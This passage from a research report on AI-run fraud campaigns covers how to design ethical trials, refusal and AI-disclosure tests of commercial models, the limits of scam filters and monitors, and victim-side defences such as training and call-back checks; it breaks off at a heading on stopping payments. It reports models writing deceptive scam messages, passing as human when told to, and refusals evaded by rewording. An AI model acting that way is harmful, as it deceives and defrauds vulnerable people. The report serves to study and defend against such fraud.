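A reasonable starting rate for compliance is 16.5%, the share who answered "yes" or "unsure" in the voice-phishing study. It is close to the 16.4% who "converted" in the trial by Yu and colleagues, although neither figure measures payments. Detecting a rise from 16.5% to 25% would take about 356 people in each of two groups.

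The interaction needs about twice as many people per cell because it combines the uncertainty of four percentages instead of two. If *p* is the average compliance rate and *d* is the interaction to be detected, then:

people per cell ≈ 7.85 × 4p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and 5% significance. With *p* = 0.2075 and *d* = 0.085, the formula gives about 715 people per cell, or 2,860 in all. Detecting an interaction half as large, 4.25 points, would take four times as many people, about 11,400.

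These figures assume a large effect. In the survey research, advance letters raised response rates by about 14% in relative terms. A similar increase here would take compliance from 16.5% to only 18.8%, and detecting it would require about 4,300 people in each group, even without comparing AI and human operators.

If many people never respond, the trial would also have to contact more people than it analyses. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 31.5% of participants answered the phone or called in. At that rate, researchers would have to contact about 9,100 people to get 2,860 respondents. They could send everyone the same first message and then randomly assign only those who reply. That would avoid many unnecessary conversations, but the results would apply only to people who answer such messages.

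### Harmless stand-ins for payment

Researchers can't ask participants to hand over their savings, so they have to ask for something else. Tu and colleagues didn't record the digits people entered, so they couldn't tell real answers from false ones, and some participants later said that theirs were false. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving each participant an invented code to keep private and checking whether the person disclosed the right one.

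Giving participants a small balance of study money would make the test more like a bank fraud. Each participant could receive £20 in an account with an invented payment company, along with the company's contact number. Some weeks later, the operator would pose as that company and ask the participant to move the money. At the end, everyone would receive the full £20 whatever they did, which would cost £57,200 for 2,860 people.

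The contact number would let researchers measure independent checks, which most experiments leave out. Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants in their policy studies from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. A similar rule in a fraud test would prevent independent checks, which are the target's best defence.

It is hard to know how well compliance with a harmless request predicts compliance with a costly one. Ruth might pay the £200 fee even if she was almost sure the call was a fraud, but she would need far more confidence in the caller to move £9,000. An operator who persuades many people that a story is possible, but few that it is likely, would therefore succeed much more often with small requests than with large ones. Behaviour in simulated phishing also depends on the request. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, 12.5% of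 recipients clicked, but in campaigns that recorded whether people submitted their credentials, only 3.0% did.

Researchers could randomly vary the balance, for instance between £5 and £50, to see how quickly compliance falls as the stakes rise. They would still have to guess at compliance for £9,000. The comparison between AI and human operators may carry over to larger sums better than the compliance rates themselves, but it could also change if one of them is good only at getting people to agree to trivial things.

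### Consent and the law

People may respond differently to a message if they know it is a test, so most realistic studies withhold some information from participants. The studies differ in what participants agree to beforehand.

Tu and colleagues called university staff without asking for their consent. Yu and colleagues tried a mock scam on participants in a long-running study of ageing without seeking further consent. For *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, researchers told volunteers that the study was about how well they "understand themselves and others" and later sent them simulated phishing emails. Gressel and colleagues' participants agreed to join a study of online relationships, knowing that the researchers would not disclose everything in advance.

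The last approach, which Gressel and colleagues call authorised deception, suits a campaign test best. Their ethics board approved it on four grounds: the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, telling participants beforehand would have defeated the purpose, no honest alternative was feasible, and participants would be debriefed immediately and could delete their data. It would be harder for a campaign that imitates bank fraud to meet the first condition, because it deliberately causes alarm. A mild story about a small study balance might meet it, but a threat of arrest probably wouldn't.

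The operator must also avoid involving people or organisations that haven't agreed to take part. Tu and colleagues invented a payroll office because the university's human resources department objected to them using its name. An invented organisation is less convincing than a real one, so the results will probably understate what a fraudster could achieve.

Ethics board approval doesn't settle whether an experiment is legal. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) warn that US anti-fraud laws can apply to research that misrepresents someone's identity. Earlier writers on phishing research thought researchers were safe because they don't intend to benefit from the deception, but Xiao and colleagues think the question is harder than that. Experiments that more closely resemble real fraud give more useful results but also need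 more legal advice.

### Debriefing and stopping rules

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what really happened. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people had understood. Tu and colleagues played the debriefing only after someone had entered a digit, so those who hung up earlier missed it. The pandemic disrupted Yu and colleagues' debriefing, which was still under way when they published their results almost two years after the calls. In a campaign test, researchers should promptly debrief everyone the operator contacted, including those who ignored the messages.

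Debriefing can't undo all the effects of a campaign test. A participant in Gressel and colleagues' study said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." People who complied may also feel foolish or fear for their jobs. CREST's *Phishing your staff* reports that employees see punishment and compulsory training after a simulated phishing test as relatively unfair, and that both seem to increase anxiety. Employers should therefore never see individual results.

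Researchers need to decide what would make them stop a trial before it begins. Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for distress, searched messages for warning signs and had a person review the chats twice a day. A moderate concern would have paused both conversations and led to a phone call the same day, and a serious one would have ended participation and led to a referral for counselling. They recorded no distress events, but only 22 people completed the study, so the true rate could still have been as high as about 13%. At that rate, about 360 people in a trial of 2,860 would experience distress. A large trial should begin with small groups and expand only if the results are reassuring.

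The whole trial should stop if, for example, the agent contacts someone outside the study or asks for real money. Other rules should limit harm to bystanders. Tu and colleagues had warned the university's IT help desk, but within five hours the journalism school had sent its staff a mass warning and the telephone office had begun blocking calls. Complaints then led the ethics board to pause the study for about 12 hours. *Users really do respond to smishing* (2022) describes similar preparation with a university IT department for a study of fraudulent text messages.

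The rules should also cover the statistics. If researchers check the results five times and stop as soon as one check is significant at the 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of a false positive. They can look early for signs of harm, but they need a stricter threshold to declare success early.

### Cheaper options

A trial with 2,860 deceived people is expensive and hard to justify unless easier methods leave an important question open.

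| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of plans | Whether the agent can devise a workable approach | Nobody responds to the plan |
| Simulated victims | Whether the agent stays consistent and recovers from doubts | Simulated people may not comply as real ones do |
| Participants warned in advance | How real people respond to the messages | They know that nothing is at stake |
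| Authorised deception | How many people comply with a harmless request | Cost, distress and legal risk |

Expert review could follow the example of Mai and colleagues, who worked with law enforcement and policy experts to write scenarios and a six-point scale for how usable a model's answers would be to a criminal. The experts' ratings agreed well (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), and an AI judge agreed with them somewhat less well (0.72). Of 20,088 responses from 14 models, 88.5% were refusals or contained only generic information. But the researchers fixed all their questions in advance, so the test couldn't show how a model would adapt to a target who had doubts. Experts can also give a high rating to a plan that would fail on the first phone call.

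Researchers can test adaptation cheaply with simulated victims if they first calibrate the simulation on human data, adjusting it until it matches one group of people and then checking it against another. The simulation should reproduce the difference between experimental conditions as well as the average compliance rate, because it could match the average and still respond wrongly to a second channel. The human data needed to calibrate simulations of multi-channel fraud don't yet exist, so simulations can't replace the first experiment with people.

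Researchers can avoid most of the deception by warning participants beforehand. In *Engineered Persuasion*, people gave details about their work and then judged phishing messages that they knew were simulated and written by AI. The researchers still listed the risk that someone might later remember a simulated message as real. A warning could lower compliance by making people suspicious or raise it by reassuring them that nothing bad can happen, so we can't treat the compliance rate as either a minimum or a maximum for people who haven't been warned. Comparing a group contacted through one channel with a group contacted through two would be more informative, because both would have had the same warning.

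### Which result would support which conclusion

Researchers should write down their interpretation before they see the results.

| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| The agent completes campaigns without help, but few people comply | It can run a campaign, and the main concern is how many people it could contact |
| The second channel adds about the same for both operators | Combining channels works, but AI gains no special advantage from it |
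| The second channel adds more for the AI | The AI makes better use of a second channel |
| The AI does better in both cells, with the same gain from the second channel | The AI is more persuasive at this task for reasons other than the number of channels |
| The agent often needs help with doubts | It can assist a fraudster but can't yet replace one |

Test designers also have to choose whether to measure the effect of adding a channel in percentage points or as a relative increase. If a second channel raises compliance from 10% to 15% for human operators and from 20% to 30% for the AI, the AI gains twice as many percentage points, but both rates rise by half. Percentage points are better for judging harm because the number of extra victims depends on them.

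A statistically insignificant result wouldn't show that a second channel makes no difference. With 715 people per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would extend about 6 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the estimate were zero, an 8.5-point advantage for AI would be unlikely, but a 5-point advantage would still be quite possible.

### What should stay unpublished

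A successful test would produce a working method of fraud along with its findings. Researchers can publish the design, the compliance rates with their uncertainty, the number and type of interventions, and any harm to participants. They should withhold the messages, the agent's instructions and software, and any ranking of which approaches worked best.

Gressel and colleagues similarly withheld their agent's code and instructions, the interview transcripts and the scam playbook, but released artificial conversations that others can use to test fraud filters. They also reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. Mai and colleagues withheld the details of how AI could assist each stage of a fraud. Akbulut and colleagues could share more of their materials because information cards about fictitious food supplements are of little use to criminals.

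Withholding material makes it harder for others to find mistakes. Gressel and colleagues allow verified researchers to request their code, subject to ethical review. Researchers testing a whole campaign could go further by giving an independent team full access to the messages and the agent, and having that team repeat part of the study before publication.

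## Safeguards in AI models and at the companies that run them

A company that offers an AI model can try to stop a manipulation campaign at several points. It can train the model to refuse or to admit that it is an AI, filter individual messages, monitor whole conversations, check who opens an account, and require consent before anyone clones a voice.

| Safeguard | Stage of a campaign it could stop |
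|---|---|
| Refusal | Planning and writing the messages |
| Admitting to being an AI | Building trust, or the moment the target has doubts |
| Message filters | Any message that is openly threatening or fraudulent |
| Conversation monitoring | Building trust, ideally before the main request |
| Account checks | Preparation, before anyone contacts the target |
| Consent for voice cloning | Imitating someone the target knows |

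### Refusal

In 2025, Heiding and Lermen tested whether six AI models would refuse to write deceptive messages, giving each model 40 requests, most of them aimed at older people. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) each complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the four categories. Each category had only ten requests, so seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Claude and GPT models still wrote some of the emails in the trial with older volunteers (22 and 33, respectively).

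In one category of prompts, the user requested a message without mentioning fraud, such as a plea for money from a grandchild in distress. The researchers counted it as a failure if the model wrote the message, though a novelist might make the same request. They acknowledge that a message's content generally doesn't reveal its sender's intention. A request for a text about an unrecognised £640 payment would look the same whether it came from Ruth's bank or from the scammers.

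Current models still differ widely. In Squire's delivery-fee test, one model refused or warned the buyer every time, while others never did. Rewording or repeating a request can also get past a refusal.

Refusals may hinder a fully automated campaign more than a human fraudster who uses AI for help. A person can write the message that the AI refuses to write, but an agent working alone may stall. If the agent had an independent 2% chance of refusing to write each reply, it would finish only about 36% of 50-reply conversations.

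### Admitting to being an AI

Gressel and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five ordinary questions about whether they were AI, 20 times each. They had given the models the persona from the seven-day chat experiment and instructed them to pass as human. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

Newer models have replaced all three, but later tests, including two by the UK's AI Security Institute, found the same weakness. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of the two, which covered six text models. With an ordinary assistant's instructions, most disclosed that they were AI almost every time. Giving the model a human name and age cut the rate to under 50% in most cases, and telling it to hide that it was an AI cut the rate to below 1.5% in all six. The rate was still below 25% when the researchers added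 a conflicting rule that the model must always disclose when asked.

The second test, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions written or spoken by people in five languages. When the models had a role but no instructions about disclosure, the disclosure rate ranged from 8% to 92% among 17 text models and from 10% to 57% among six speech models. GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and the newer GPT-5.1 86%, so developers can evidently improve this behaviour. But the improvement proved fragile in further tests of the three best text models and three best speech models.

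| Instructions to the model | Replies that disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 75–91% |
| A role, such as customer service agent | 52–78% |
| An order to hide being an AI | 3–27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 fell from close to 90% to below 5%. That model and GPT-5.1 are among the newest in these studies, and no one seems to have published a disclosure test of the models released in late 2026.

In the main *RealityTest* comparison, the wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. A model can therefore pass a test that uses a few standard questions and still mislead someone who asks differently. GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice than by text in Gausen and colleagues' test, but all four models that *RealityTest* tested in both forms disclosed slightly less often by voice. The spoken and written questions in *RealityTest* differed, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

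Most people also don't ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* described a conversation to about 750 people and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the answers were direct questions. If 31% of targets ask directly and the model discloses 3% to 27% of the time, between 1% and 8% of targets would learn the truth that way. The real share would probably be lower, because nobody prompts a fraud victim to wonder whether the other party is an AI. Some of the other answers, such as ending the conversation or looking for confirmation elsewhere, would protect people better because they don't depend on an honest reply.

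A model may also fail to disclose that it is an AI when no one has told it to hide this. *RealityTest* covers direct questions, whereas *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models with questions about their knowledge and expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when playing a professional. Explicit permission to disclose raised the rate substantially while the models kept their roles, so some of them had probably stayed in character because they weren't instructed otherwise.

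Disclosure would help most against romance baiting, because a victim who learns that her admirer is software has lost the reason for the relationship. It would help Ruth less, because banks also use automated assistants, and a caller that disclosed that it was automated could still claim to be from her bank.

### Filters that read one message at a time

A message filter is a separate program that checks what a model receives or writes and flags prohibited content. Gressel and colleagues ran three of them on 250 artificial conversations of each kind and counted a conversation as flagged if any message set off the filter.

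| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

No tool correctly identified a romance-baiting conversation. The researchers read the flagged conversations and found that every flag was a false alarm about something else, such as a friendly joke about awkwardness classed as harassment. OpenAI's 18.8% flag rate may partly reflect the length of the conversations, which ran for seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. At that length, a filter that wrongly flagged one turn in 1,350 would flag about 19% of conversations.

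The filters missed romance baiting because each message is harmless by itself, and the manipulation lies in the plan that connects them. It is normal to ask about someone's day, remember her sister's name or mention a good week at work. A tax scam is short and contains threats and demands, which match Llama Guard's categories for crime. The other two tools mainly detect abusive or harmful language, which a polite fraudster doesn't use.

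The test may understate how well filters work, because the romance conversations stopped before the request for money, which a filter might still catch. It may also overstate how well they work, because GPT-4.1 wrote all the conversations, including the tax scams, and real fraudsters may be less obvious than the ones a model writes. Ruth's caller, who set a deadline and warned her about her savings, resembles the tax scam, but the text and email she received would probably get past a filter.

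### Monitoring whole conversations

Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for patterns over time, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of investments. Several research systems do something similar. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) used GPT-4o to assign messages to seven stages of a romance scam, with earlier messages as context. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of the conversation. The system was 97.8% accurate on 278 test conversations. Without the summary, it missed more scams and detected others later.

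Recognising a scam is easier than following its progress. *PreScam* (2026) turned 177,989 user reports into 11,573 structured conversations and tested whether models could predict how close each conversation was to its end and what the scammer would do next. The models picked up some cues but struggled to track how the risk grew, which a monitor must do to intervene before the victim pays.

Even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms if scams are rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is a scam, and that a detector catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Among a million conversations, 100 are scams and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are right is:

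95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is right. For half of them to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless conversation in 10,500. The published tests are far too small to show a rate that low. Even if all 278 conversations had been harmless and the system had flagged none, we could conclude only that its false alarm rate was probably below about 1%. The same system caught every scam in another collection, but that collection contained only scams, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

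The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common scams are where the monitor runs. If 1 conversation in 100 were a scam, perhaps among new contacts on a dating site, about 49% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

A company could also review alerts in stages. Suppose a second check looks at the account instead of the words, for example whether it is running dozens of similar relationships at once. If this check confirms 80% of the real scams and 1% of the false alarms, 76 scams and about 100 harmless conversations remain. Human reviewers then have about 176 conversations to read instead of 10,094, and 43% of the remaining alerts are correct, but the second check misses 19 scams that the first one caught.

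This calculation assumes that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first, but a business that runs many companion characters might set off both. If the second check passed 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, only about 7% of the remaining alerts would be right. A company that ignored this overlap would repeat Ruth's mistake of counting three messages from one sender as separate evidence.

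Both checks require collecting private information. The first involves reading intimate conversations for weeks, and the second involves linking them to an account's other activity. Without the second check, human reviewers would read the private chats of almost 10,000 innocent people to find 95 scams. Federated learning can limit the collection by training a shared detector on many devices without gathering everyone's messages in one place. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies this method to scam detection. The method protects the training data, but a person who reviews an alert still has to see some of the conversation.

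How accurate an alert must be depends on what the company does with it. A mistaken warning on a possible victim's phone distracts her only briefly, so a fairly high error rate may be acceptable. Closing an account on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. But a model provider's customer is often the fraudster, and warning him would not protect anyone.

Model providers may also never see the most revealing part of the scam. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff take over before the large payments. If the AI only builds the friendship, the provider sees those messages but not the later ones about investments. The chat app carries all the messages, but if only the two users can decrypt them, the monitor would have to run on a user's phone.

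### Account checks and voice-cloning consent

Identity checks on accounts are meant to make fraudsters identifiable before they start, and they make it harder for banned users to return. Providers have reported banning scam networks, but those reports don't show how many people the checks deterred.

The clearest comparison of such controls covers voice cloning. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025 by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, examined six products and found that four lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami described the consent checks, and Claburn reported in The Register what each company required to open an account.

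| Company | Evidence of consent | To open an account |
|---|---|---|
| Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT | Ticking a box | Name and email address |
| ElevenLabs | Ticking a box | More than a name and email address |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time | More than a name and email address |
| Descript | A recording of a specific consent statement | Name and email address |

Consumer Reports easily got around Resemble's consent check and considered Descript's only somewhat effective. Descript's consent check was still the strongest, but its account checks were among the weakest, so ranking the companies on either measure alone would be misleading. The companies may have changed their rules since then, and there seems to be no newer similar assessment.

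A good consent check could stop a fraudster from imitating the voice of a victim's daughter or a company's finance chief, but it would not have helped Ruth, whose caller had no familiar voice to imitate. In the voice-phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, the strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, and a caller can seem persuasive in a stranger's voice.

### When each company sees one part

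Ruth's fraudsters could write the text message with one company's model, generate the caller's voice with another's, and send the email through a third. The first company would see a short payment alert, the second would see one side of a phone conversation, and the third would see a case number under a logo. None would see that the fraudsters were using all three messages to press the same person to do the same thing.

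Suppose each company notices something 20 times as likely in a fraud as in honest use. If 1 campaign in 10,000 is fraudulent, one such signal raises the probability of fraud to only 0.2%. Three independent signals raise it to about 44%. But a genuine bank also texts, calls and emails customers about the same problem, so the second and third signals add less evidence. If each of those two is only three times as likely in a fraud, the three signals raise the probability to about 1.8%.

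To combine the signals, the companies need an identifier that links them. The recipient's phone number or email address would work well, but sharing it would reveal who is in contact with whom, even though the vast majority of these people are not victims. Companies could instead share the fraudsters' web addresses, phone numbers and payment details. That would expose fewer innocent people, though fraudsters can replace a web address more easily than a victim can change her phone number.

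Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much fraud AI companies, platforms and banks prevent by sharing signals. Heiding and Lermen describe AI companies' current efforts against misuse as voluntary and inconsistent. They suggest requiring companies to monitor and disrupt such threats, and possibly holding them liable for losses when their safeguards are inadequate. Liability would be hard to divide in Ruth's case because each company could reasonably argue that its own part looked harmless.

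The rules also differ by channel. American rules for authenticating callers cover phone calls but not texts, and the mandatory lists of blocked numbers don't cover apps such as WhatsApp, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The law firm Covington notes that the EU's guidelines on AI transparency don't treat a platform that only passes on AI content as a "deployer", the legal term for an organisation using an AI system. The guidelines only encourage such platforms to preserve the marks that identify content as AI-generated.

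Those marks could become a shared signal that contains no personal information. A voice company could embed one in its audio, and a phone could check for it during a call. Gausen and colleagues point out that audio marks must survive compression and format changes, and that detecting synthetic speech during a live call remains difficult. A mark would also show only that the voice is artificial, so it would not distinguish a manipulative call from an honest automated one.

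### Open-weight models and legitimate uses

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. The developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it, and the developer can't read their conversations or close their accounts. Safeguards at companies such as OpenAI therefore can't stop a gang that is willing to run its own model. They can still make fraud less profitable if the gang's own model is less convincing or costs more to maintain. Gressel and colleagues focused on commercial models because these were the most powerful and the scam compounds were already using them.

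Strict safeguards also affect people with honest reasons to ask for similar text. A crime writer needs a believable con artist, a sales assistant may mention that an offer ends on Friday, and users of companion apps choose a character that behaves like a person. For disclosure, Gausen and colleagues suggest letting an AI stay in character as long as it admits to being an AI when asked. A companion could say yes if its user asked whether it was her girlfriend, but it would have to say it was an AI if she asked whether it was human.

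This is a reasonable compromise for a user who chose the companion, since she already knows it is an AI. It gives less protection to the person most at risk, who never suspected she was talking to one.

Refusal and monitoring are hard to get right because the same words can serve fiction or fraud. A model connected to a phone service could write a threatening call for a novel but refuse to place it, which would leave the novelist's work unaffected. A person could still copy the words into another service.

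### Legal duties to disclose AI

The EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice must come at the start of the first interaction unless the fact is obvious, so people don't have to think to ask. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to what those systems generate. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

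The EU's non-binding guidelines, published in July 2026, apply the duty to AI agents. An agent has to disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for, as the law firm William Fry explains in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to make these disclosures wherever contact is reasonably likely. Article 50 also covers open-source systems, as Forkast notes, but a legal duty can't stop someone from removing the notice.

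The duty to disclose falls on the provider of the finished system. A gang that builds its own calling agent on a commercial model might count as that provider, but it would be unlikely to follow a transparency rule while committing fraud. The law could help more by pushing model companies to make disclosure difficult to switch off, though it was far from difficult in the models the AI Security Institute tested.

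American law is patchier. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all require disclosure, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that businesses use for purposes such as customer service. Washington's will go furthest, by requiring providers to stop their chatbots from telling any user that they are human. A separate New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human when talking to children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah also have laws that cover more than companion chatbots, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes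 AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices, so callers need the recipient's prior consent (Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA unsolicited robocall ban now includes AI generated voices* (2024)). The commission has also proposed requiring callers to disclose the use of AI during the call, and the privacy group EPIC wants explicit consent for any call that clones a real person's voice. In May 2026, a federal requirement to disclose AI in robocalls that imitate a human was still only a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. Enforcement is weak even under the older rules. Between 2018 and 2023, the commission referred nine robocall cases to the Department of Justice to collect fines, and the department actively pursued two of them.

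## Safeguards around the victim: training, phone networks and banks

AI companies' safeguards wouldn't help Ruth if the gang ran its own model. The people and firms around her could still stop the campaign before the first message arrives, while she is on the phone, when she pays, or after the money has left.

### Training before anyone makes contact

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this for eight months in 2023 with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned employees to four groups, each with a different kind of lesson, or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Averaged over ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group and 12.0% of the other groups clicked, a difference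 of 1.7 percentage points before rounding.

The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of employees clicked on a message about an Outlook password, compared with about 31% for one about the vacation policy. Employees who had just taken the compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year.

Few employees engaged with the lessons. Only those who clicked on an email received one, and more than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

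Researchers at ETH Zurich found that training could even backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they fell for a phishing test. That half committed 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. A false sense of security may explain the difference. Of the people who remembered the page when questioned later, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe.

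The team's second field study suggests that the reminder matters more than the lesson. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. After failing a test, some employees received a lesson and others received only an email warning of the consequences of failing again. Among people who failed at least one test, 1 of 151 with the lesson and 2 of 136 with the warning fell for all three emails, compared with 10 of 127 who received neither. Most interviewees had not read the lesson. They generally knew the signs of phishing but had been too busy to look for them.

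*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found no significant effect of training among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. Employees clicked on 7% of the phishing emails that were easy to spot and 15% of the hard ones, which had few visible mistakes and suited the recipient's work. A language model can help attackers write emails like the hard ones, so it could increase clicks by more than this kind of training reduces them.

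UC San Diego reports that the researchers recommend two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. Neither depends on a busy person's attention. But they protect accounts from intruders, so they wouldn't stop a transfer that Ruth logs in and makes herself.

### When the training covers one channel and the fraud uses several

Lessons for the public have had better results than workplace training. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which short online lessons meaningfully reduced susceptibility to fraud in a representative sample of US adults. The effect lasted at least three months after a reminder.

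But a lesson about email may not help much on the phone. It typically teaches people to inspect links and sender addresses, which a call doesn't have. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson point out that a live call also leaves less time to think than an email does.

A second channel can also settle doubts about the first. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, 12 people received the same five stories through several channels. They said they would respond to 48% of the ordinary phishing emails but only 7% of the phone calls, often because they thought the matter belonged in an email. In a multi-channel campaign, an email might already have arrived, so the call would no longer seem out of place. However, the sample was tiny, and participants judged each message separately.

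Lessons may not even carry over from one email to the next. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, employees who clicked on a simulated email immediately saw a lesson. They were especially likely to click again if the next email used similar cues. If the lesson had taught them to recognise those cues, we would expect the opposite.

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* reports a more encouraging experiment with telephone warnings. Volunteers called 895 past fraud victims, warning some about a particular fraud, warning others about a different one, and asking the rest only about television. Two or four weeks later, the researchers tried a mock version of the first fraud on them. Both warnings reduced susceptibility. The matching warning produced more outright refusals, but its effect seemed to fade faster.

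This shows that a warning about one story can help against another, but not that a lesson about email helps with a phone call. A rule about the request itself should be the easiest to carry over between channels. If Ruth knows that her bank will never ask her to move savings to keep them safe, she can apply that rule to a text, a call or an email.

### Phone networks and warnings on the screen

Phone companies can remove some false cues before they reach the target. With caller-ID authentication, the caller's phone company adds a digital signature vouching for the caller's right to use the number. This makes it harder for a fraudster to display a bank's number. Tu and colleagues recommended authentication after their trial of scam calls but did not test it. A valid signature doesn't show that the caller is honest, so a gang can still pass the check by renting an ordinary number.

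Singapore has applied a similar idea to text messages. Since January 2023, organisations that want their name to appear as the sender have had to register it, and phones label texts from unregistered names as likely scams. This would probably have foiled the text sent in the name of Ruth's bank. Banks in Singapore had already stopped putting links in texts to customers in 2022, so a fall in text scams after registration became compulsory could not be credited to the registry alone. Gangs can also switch to messaging apps, which the registry doesn't cover.

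Some phones can now analyse a call as it happens and warn the person who answered. Email provides evidence about how people respond to such warnings. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the group without warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 in the group that saw a short warning above each simulated email. A longer warning that gave reasons was not significantly more effective.

That is a reduction of about two-thirds, but the researchers put the warning on every simulated phishing email those groups received. If a phone recognised only half of fraudulent calls and its warnings worked as well as the email warnings, compliance would fall by about one-third. Ruth's caller could also try to talk her out of believing the warning, whereas an email can't respond once she begins to doubt the message.

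### Checks the target makes herself

Official advice usually recommends ringing back on a known number, agreeing a code word with relatives, or talking to someone else before paying. Each check brings in information from outside the conversation, so it can be more useful than another message from the caller.

| Check | Why it can work | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ringing back on a known number | The fraudster doesn't choose who answers | The number came from the fraudster or a fake website, or the gang intercepts the call |
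| Family code word | Someone who copies a relative's voice still doesn't know the word | The gang can read messages containing the word, or the target says it first |
| Asking another person | The other person isn't under the caller's pressure | The "adviser" belongs to the gang, or the target hides what is happening |

A code word is useful against a cloned voice but wouldn't help Ruth, who has no shared secret with her bank's fraud team. The experiments with nurses and hospital teams suggest that consulting someone works best if that person is independent and has time to think.

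Even occasional interception makes a call-back much less informative. In the earlier example, bank staff wrongly confirmed 1% of fraudulent calls. If the gang intercepts one call-back in ten, about 11% of fraudulent calls will be confirmed, and a confirmation will raise Ruth's estimate that the call is genuine from 21% to only about 70%, rather than 96%. Calling back is still worthwhile, but for a large payment she would do better to visit a branch or check another way as well.

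People also have to remember to check. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues gave some university staff in the Netherlands a leaflet about scams and a card holder reminding them to verify all requests. A caller later asked 48 people to download and run a program from an untrusted website.

| When staff received the leaflet | Complied |
|---|---|
| Never, or they didn't remember it | 12 of 26 (46%) |
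| One week before the call | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks before the call | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The groups are too small to conclude with confidence that the advice works for a week and then wears off. An exact test gives a *p* of about 0.06 both for the difference between the first two groups and for the difference between the last two. The researchers also counted anyone who had forgotten the leaflet as untrained, so the groups were no longer random. The leaflet explained how scams work as well as telling people to verify requests, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the verification rule.

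### Stopping the payment

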